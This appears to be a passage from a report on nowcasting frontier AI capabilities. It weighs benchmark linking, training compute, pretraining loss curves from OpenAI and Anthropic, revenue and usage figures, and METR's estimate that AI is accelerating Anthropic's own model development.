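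Results were weaker where the work required judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Recording only whether each design was useful would have missed this improvement, so graded ratings can preserve information that pass-or-fail scoring loses.

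Hard-to-verify tasks may resist saturation for longer, but they are harder to turn into a time series because people have to judge the answers and can disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. In its September pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested capabilities with only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. Five demanding tasks can show that a model has reached a new level, but they are too few to support a narrow confidence interval.

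### Linking an old benchmark to its replacement

When a benchmark saturates, researchers can write a harder one, but to continue the same series they also need models tested on both. As Epoch AI points out, a benchmark can compare only models that score in the middle of its range, so the linking models must score in the middle on both.

According to the information formula, the gap in difficulty between an old benchmark and a new one is harder to estimate precisely when the step up is too large. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and the new one 175, and both have ARC-AGI's slope and the assumed noise of 0.08. A model at 160, halfway between them, should score 96% on the old benchmark and 4% on the new one. Scores from ten such models would give an estimate of the gap with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the new benchmark had a difficulty of 155 instead, scores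 from ten models at 150 would give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

An error in the link shifts every later model's score by the same amount, so testing more new models does not reduce it. The errors also accumulate. After four replacements, each with an error of 1.7 points, the error in the newest models' scores relative to the oldest would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The ECI reduces this problem by using many benchmarks that overlap in time, so its scale does not depend on a single chain.

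METR changed its task suite cautiously in January 2026, keeping 155 of the 170 old tasks and adding 73, for a total of 228. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. This is only partly reassuring, because the two versions also share 1,707 individual attempts, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the versions are not independent replications. METR did not re-estimate some of the other models because they were no longer publicly available. Nowcasters should therefore run outgoing models on new benchmarks while they still can.

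Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee calculates. If 61% of attempts succeed, as in HCAST, and failed attempts take just as long, each success would cost about $13,000. Getting three successes on each of 20 such tasks would cost nearly $800,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, since Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs.

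Timing one person on a task is only slightly more precise than asking a researcher to estimate the time. METR estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of three of the true value, compared with a factor of four for researchers' estimates. Three successful attempts would reduce the factor for human times to about 1.8. For a fixed budget, many long tasks with estimated times may therefore be better than a few with measured times, provided that enough are measured to check the estimates. Researchers' estimates might be less accurate for month-long tasks than for the shorter ones METR used in this comparison.

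Longer tasks may also be easier to divide. Cotra argues that people can usually split a month of software work into smaller pieces, but not an hour of debugging. If AI agents could manage large projects this way, a model that handled 80-hour tasks might also handle much longer ones. Difficulty would then hardly increase with human time, as is already the case between 2 and 30 minutes, and a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen time horizons. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the near-linear relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond 30 hours.

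A new benchmark can also measure a different mix of skills from the old one, and linking the two then counts part of that difference as difficulty. Suppose all the linking models come from one company, and its models are 3 points weaker in the new benchmark's field than in general. The new benchmark will seem 3 points harder than it is, and every other company's models will appear 3 points too capable. Using linking models from several companies limits this error.

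The difference can be very large when the new measure is real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since METR did not measure these horizons directly. Naam also discusses the objection that impossible tasks could contribute to the gap. If no one can fulfill more than a fifth of the requests at a company, no model can reach 80%.

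Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models directly on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI values. This result makes it less likely that the gap is only an artefact. Nowcasters could regain information about the frontier by replacing saturated tests with tasks like these, but they would have to treat the results as a separate indicator until enough models had taken both kinds of test.

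## Training compute and pretraining loss as indicators

Benchmark scores are available only after a company has finished a model and someone has tested it, and they cannot exceed 100%. Training compute and pretraining loss, the two main indicators drawn from a model's training, can be available earlier and have no such ceiling. However, neither has kept the stable relation to capability that a standard nowcasting model depends on.

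### Estimating training compute from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text in its training data, anyone can estimate the number of operations. A model's parameters are the numerical settings it learns, and a token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

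training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Frontier developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders often start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose the same model trained for 65 days (5.6 million seconds) on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The result is again 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

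Errors in these inputs multiply. Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips and the training time only to within a factor of two each, and utilisation to within a factor of 1.3, all with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as √((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.3)²) = 1.01, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.8. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to almost 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2024, the confidence ratings in Epoch AI's database of models have also represented 90% intervals.

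Some errors are much larger than this. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The technical name of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, 397B-A17B, indicates that it has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 23. Reinforcement learning also adds compute, because the model generates many attempts at each task, and outsiders usually know even less about this stage than about pretraining.

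### Chips as an early signal

Compute is attractive to a nowcaster because outsiders can often see a data centre and its power lines long before there is a model to test. A company has to buy chips, build or rent a data centre and connect it to a power supply before it can train a large model, and the training itself takes weeks or months.

A data centre's capacity sets an upper limit on the compute for a training run, but it isn't enough to work out how much the company uses. With 100,000 of the chips in the example, a company could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It could instead divide the chips between serving customers, running experiments and training several smaller models.

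The gap between the limit and actual use seems to be large at Anthropic. In early December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. McCandlish did not give a figure for any particular model, so his statement only sets an upper limit for most of them. But it suggests that outside estimates have been too high on average, and averaging more estimates would not correct an error they all share.

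Timing can also change for reasons unrelated to hardware. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A nowcast based on chips would have dated the model too early.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that computing power drives progress over periods of several years, and that important algorithmic advances tend to come to those with access to it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives compute less weight, holding that algorithmic progress has been so fast that a training run's total compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

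These views can be reconciled. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total computing power may therefore be a useful indicator of how fast its models will improve over the next few years, even if the compute used in one training run is a poor guide to how good that model is.

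### Why the same compute buys more each year

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2024 would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the end of 2025 and 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the end of 2026. The factor of 2.8 in the earlier error calculation therefore corresponds to about seven months of algorithmic progress.

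A nowcaster could correct for a steady drift by multiplying compute by six for each year, but the correction is accurate only if the estimated rate is. If the true rate were ninefold a year, the corrected figure would be too low by a factor of 2.25 after two years.

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, efficiency improved by a factor of 44 over six years, or slightly less than doubled each year.

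That is far below sixfold. But Patel and Han studied only pretraining with public methods, in runs more than a million times smaller than those near the frontier, and judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate uses the scores of finished models, so it should also include gains from reinforcement learning. Neither figure is obviously right for a nowcast of the frontier, and a nowcaster should probably estimate the rate along with the other unknowns.

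The large role of data makes outside estimates in particular less reliable, because a company that filters its training text better will get a better model from the same chips, training time and electricity.

### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss avoids much of this problem because it measures a result of training. If a company improves its data or training method so that the model predicts text better, the loss falls even if compute stays the same.

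Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and gives a probability for every possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens that actually came next. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.6 and "chocolate" 0.1:

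loss = (1.61 + 0.51 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.47

This loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.47 ≈ 4.3. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 4.3 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) emphasises that prediction is also equivalent to compression. A good predictor can store likely text in little space because it needs only enough information to correct its guesses. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits per token, so a loss of 1.47 corresponds to 2.1 bits.

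The test text must be held out from training, because the model could otherwise get a low loss by memorising it. OpenAI uses its internal codebase. In a conversation quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, members of the team behind that model called the codebase a very good held-out set because they knew it was not public. They also said that they could predict a model's loss before training it. A company can therefore forecast loss from planned compute, and then the strength of the pretrained model from that loss, a use that Kaplan also describes.

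### OpenAI's series and the break in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one, all measured on the same held-out code. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

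GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model has 0.732. The gap of 0.029 corresponds to about two months of progress at the new rate, but 16 months at the old one. How many months OpenAI's internal frontier is ahead of its public one therefore depends almost entirely on whether the break is real.

The fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from about a dozen points. Some of these points may not be fully independent. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, which suggests they share a pretrained model or use very similar ones. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times, which represents the evidence better than a single figure of 7.1.

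The dates add some uncertainty too, because OpenAI's chart shows when the company released or evaluated each model, not when pretraining ended. If it released one model six months after pretraining and the next after only two, the loss would appear to fall faster than it did.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens produced by the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 920 longer tokens, an equally good model would still have a total loss of 900, but its average would be 900/920,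 or about 0.98.

In this example, the change of tokenizer offsets three and a half years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. The switch came in 2024, so it could not by itself have created a break in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer, the uncorrected series would understate the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat. If the true early rate were 0.05 a year, the acceleration would be about threefold.

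A second doubt is about the held-out code. OpenAI acknowledges that there is not much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. AI models may also have written part of the held-out code. If so, newer models' loss on it would be lower partly because it resembles their own output.

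Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December in reply to OpenAI, provides a partial check. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model from that November, or about 0.043 a year.

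By this rough comparison, Anthropic's decline became about 2.4 times as fast. The endpoints are models of different sizes, so the factor could easily be somewhat higher or lower. Ending on an unreleased model probably exaggerates it, because that model's date includes no wait before release. Still, these figures show nothing close to a sevenfold acceleration. Either OpenAI made unusual progress in pretraining after a slow period, or its test exaggerates the change. Publishing the same models' loss on ordinary text, measured per character instead of per token, would do much to settle the question.

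### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. The table compares loss with two capability indices. The AECI is Anthropic's internal adaptation of the ECI and is not directly comparable with it. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss (company's own units) | AECI | Public ECI (90% interval) |
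|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, but they span more than ten points on both indices. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores about ten points lower on capability. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it was replying to a competitor's proposal for limits based on loss. But Epoch AI's public index, in the last column, gives the same ordering, and its intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap.

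Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 mostly answer straight away. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. A measurement taken between the two stages can only capture the knowledge.

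It is hard to say exactly how much reinforcement learning contributed because, according to Epoch AI, heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months. Progress did not accelerate on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That would make sense if the new training mainly helped with tasks where a model can work for longer or use tools.

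The timing also varied by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If this is right, a nowcast should let the relation between loss and capability change at different times for different companies.

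OpenAI's models improved quickly on the public ECI in 2024 and 2025, while their pretraining loss hardly moved. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, but their ECI scores are 27 points apart. Loss began to fall quickly in 2026, more than a year after ECI gains sped up, but ECI gains did not speed up again to match. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026, a rate of about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's figure for the whole frontier since the first reasoning models is 14 points a year.

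On 5 December, METR suggested that differences in how much models benefit from producing more output tokens could explain a break in loss without a break in the ECI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For example, if better pretraining began to contribute more just as the gains from longer reasoning slowed, the ECI could keep rising at the same pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual research. Alternatively, the loss series may overstate the improvement, leaving less to explain.

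### Capability at fixed perplexity

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can measure loss on the same text for all of them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used this to estimate how much capability rises when loss stays the same. The sample consisted of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model and fitted:

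ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at fixed loss, is estimated at 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose over the same era. By this estimate, the frontier would keep rising at roughly half its pace even if pretraining stopped improving.

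Ivanov's measurements avoid several of the problems with OpenAI's series. They correct for differences between tokenizers, and all the test text postdates the models' training data. Ivanov used separate sets of web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of set hardly affected the result. This weakens the objection that code is a special case, at least for open-weight models.

The 52% figure is probably more useful as a rough estimate than as a constant. The sample has nineteen models from a limited number of developers, so one company's practices could influence the result, and restricting the sample to a single developer sometimes changed the estimate considerably. If loss is a noisy measure of pretraining quality, the regression will also underestimate how much of the improvement is due to loss and, because newer models tend to have lower loss, overestimate how much is due to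 release date.

The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with reasoning. Claude gained 10.5 AECI points in the eight months between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, a rate of 15 points a year at constant loss. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points in 11 months. Both rates are more than twice Ivanov's estimate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, and these cases suggest it would not have applied in 2024 and early 2025.

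### Using loss in a nowcast

Despite these problems, loss can give a rough estimate of the capabilities of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. 机器之心 lists loss and AECI for four Claude models released since June 2026 and for three unreleased ones. A line fitted to the four released models predicts AECI from loss, and the table shows its predictions for the unreleased models.

| Unreleased Claude model | Loss | AECI predicted from loss | Actual AECI |
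|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

The predictions miss by less than 3 points on average. Using the index of the best released model, 179.4, for all three would miss by 4.3. Four models are very few for fitting a line, and this line overestimates all three unreleased models. But nowcasters face the same situation, because the public often sees only released models. With a published loss value, they could detect a jump inside a company before anyone outside had tested the model.

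Small differences in loss can be a poor guide to differences in the index. The August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index value (175.8 against 177.4). Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the August model and scored 3.6 points higher. Differences in later training could easily explain both cases.

A nowcasting model could allow for this by replacing the fixed loading with one that changes over time:

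index = αₜ − βₜ × loss + noise

Here αₜ captures improvements that leave loss unchanged, such as better reinforcement learning, and βₜ is the number of index points that a unit of loss is worth at time t. Each would have its own equation, like the factor in a GDP model:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + usual gain + shock

Each company would need its own α and β, because the companies' losses are in different units and their training methods change at different times. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would be a reasonable starting value for the usual gain in α. The shocks would occasionally have to be large. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, the AECI rose 15.5 points with no change in loss, compared with a usual gain of about four over that period. The New York Fed's outlier term, which lets a shock be several times its normal size for one month, would suit such an event if the effect on α were permanent.

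β is likely to drift because loss has a floor. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much. This "unknown floor" is one of four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, recount. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 would have removed 47% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 70%. As models approach the floor, each further reduction in loss may represent a larger improvement than before, so a constant β would increasingly underestimate progress.

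A change of training method can also shift the loss without changing capability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways this could happen, including a different schedule for shrinking updates near the end of training, or an objective other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A nowcaster unaware of such a change would mistake it for a drop in capability. The safest response is to start a new α whenever a company reports a major change of method, and to widen the uncertainty band until a few models have both a loss and an index value.

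With few models per company, the estimates of α and β would remain imprecise, so loss should have the most influence when other data are scarce. Suppose the errors in predicting a new model's index have a standard deviation of 4 points using the trend and 3 points using loss. If these errors are independent, loss gets 64% of the weight and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Adding benchmark results that estimate the index with a standard deviation of 1.5 points reduces the weight on loss to 18%.

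## Revenue, use and work done as indicators

Unlike compute and loss, which describe how a company made a model, deployment data show how much people pay for it, how often they use it and how much of their work it takes over. A company can't easily raise these figures by training a model on a particular test. But they depend on prices, marketing, product design and habit as well as capability, and many come from companies that are raising money.

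### Why a rise in use does not reveal capability

A simple measurement equation for use is:

uₜ = λCₜ − ηpₜ + dₜ + eₜ

Here uₜ is the logarithm of the number of tasks people give to AI in month t. Cₜ is the capability of the models they can buy, and λ is the effect of one index point of capability on uₜ. pₜ is the logarithm of the price per task, and η measures how strongly customers react to it. dₜ is the diffusion delay, which starts far below zero and rises towards zero as people who would benefit from AI start using it. eₜ is everything else that affects use, such as an advertising campaign, a better app or the school holidays.

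Suppose λ is 0.05, η is 1 and use doubles in a year, which raises its logarithm by 0.69. A 14-point rise in capability could alone produce this increase, but so could a halving of the price or a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of potential users who have adopted AI. Published prices help to separate the second case from the others, but nobody publishes the number of potential users.

Revenue is price multiplied by the number of tasks, so its logarithm is:

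λCₜ + (1 − η)pₜ + dₜ + eₜ

If η is 1, a price cut brings in just enough new business to leave revenue unchanged, so the price term disappears. If η is 0.5, halving the price lowers revenue by 29%, and a nowcaster could mistake this for a fall in capability.

Slow adoption also delays the signal. Suppose customers each month close 10% of the gap between their current use and the level that would suit the current models. Three months after capability starts to rise faster, only 27% of the acceleration would have appeared in the growth of use. If capability stopped improving, use would still be growing a year later.

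The terms other than capability can be very large. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 compared Claude use across countries, relative to their working-age populations. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its population and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference at the same level of capability. With λ at 0.05, capability would have to differ by 63 index points to have the same effect.

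### Revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report that cites anonymous sources.

Annualised revenue scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so $4.2 billion in one month becomes about $50 billion. The period can be a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, but Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of use based on recent data.

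In September, news reports had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The change in accounting lowers the figure by 0.34 on the logarithmic scale, or 6.7 index points in the example, which is about half a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate for the frontier. A nowcaster who entered $70 billion for September and $50 billion for November would have recorded a fall in revenue that did not occur.

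How companies count partner sales also affects comparisons between them. Willison (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* article from August, gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's as over $40 billion. If OpenAI's partner sales were in the same proportion then, its revenue on Anthropic's basis would have been about $56 billion, and the gap would have been about $9 billion instead of $25 billion.

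New models do affect revenue. The same article credits the July launch of GPT-5.6 with much of a 35% rise in OpenAI's revenue that quarter. The later standstill is harder to interpret. The *Journal*'s sources partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October. The reception also wasn't uniformly poor. Forlini quotes an early tester who did not recommend the model over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding but thought it excelled in a few areas.

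Competition may be a better explanation. Customers choose between companies, so a company's revenue depends more on its lead over its rivals than on the absolute quality of its models. Forlini mentions that Google's Neon model was gaining market share and that Anthropic had done well with business customers. If every company's models improved equally, the frontier would move, but no company would gain customers from the others. The industry's total revenue would be a better indicator, provided all companies counted revenue the same way.

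Even total revenue is a poor guide to the very best models. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Most spending may go to models that are good enough for the price. Revenue would then track the best capabilities available at ordinary prices and miss a jump in what the most expensive model can do. OpenAI's growing advertising business further weakens the link between revenue and capability, because it earns money from users' attention.

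### User counts and surveys

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). This count doesn't fall when people lose interest. Meta can also promote Muse to the users of its social networks, so the count probably reflects Meta's reach more than the agent's ability.

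Surveys can show what people do with AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. Like a benchmark score, this share has a ceiling, and it doesn't rise when scientists who already use AI daily get a better model. The same scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. This figure has more room to grow, but it depends on their own estimates.

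People may be bad at estimating how much AI has changed the value of their work. When METR (2026) asked survey respondents to do so, they looked back and put the change at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But METR's randomised trial in early 2025 had found that AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower. The people and tasks were different, so the results don't strictly conflict. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

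Measuring speed directly has become harder as AI has improved. In a follow-up to the trial, METR (2026) found that the study was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR thinks this is mainly because developers now expect more from AI, although cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. The result is therefore probably a lower bound, and the bias will grow as the tools get better. In a nowcasting model, this indicator's loading would shrink when capability was rising fastest.

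### Code and research inside laboratories

Staff at AI companies use new models before the public can, so data on their work could reveal progress before public benchmarks do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a related case for such data, arguing that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude's share at 80%, while The Decoder's report on Anthropic's essay put it at over 90%. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's securities filing that month gave a share of over 90% of the company's code contributions for September. A share above 90% can't rise much further, so analysts have turned to the volume of code.

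The volume figures are hard to reconcile. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. For the third quarter, the filing reports daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. Part of the jump may come from the different baselines and definitions. With a 45-fold increase, Claude would have to write about 98% of the code for engineers to be writing no more themselves than in 2024. The published share of "over 90%" is compatible with that but too imprecise to confirm it.

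More code also doesn't mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that assumption and guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The disagreement is mostly about the value of the extra code, which line counts don't measure.

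The tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit the overall gain. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If researchers spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes that part 8 times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) = 1.5 times as fast. If they spend 60% of their time coding, it becomes 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, including work other than coding. It published the estimate with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's own models rate Claude's contribution, so a new model that gave higher ratings would raise the share even if the work had not changed. Anthropic could check for this by having each new model rate the same sample of past projects.

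### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated in a November study that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The study took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

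The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had doubts that this interval does not account for, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. One of these doubts is that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks whose results are hard to grade.

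Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate from released models alone. Data on unreleased models can therefore reveal a change of pace earlier, although the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval.

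METR offers two possible reasons why including other companies' models lowers its estimate to 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The choice of tests might also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. If so, part of the acceleration could be specific to coding.

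Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that METR's tentative guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

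Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. If compute and better algorithms each contributed half of earlier progress, and compute keeps its pace, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and combine as √(labour × compute), tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on a speedup of roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally.

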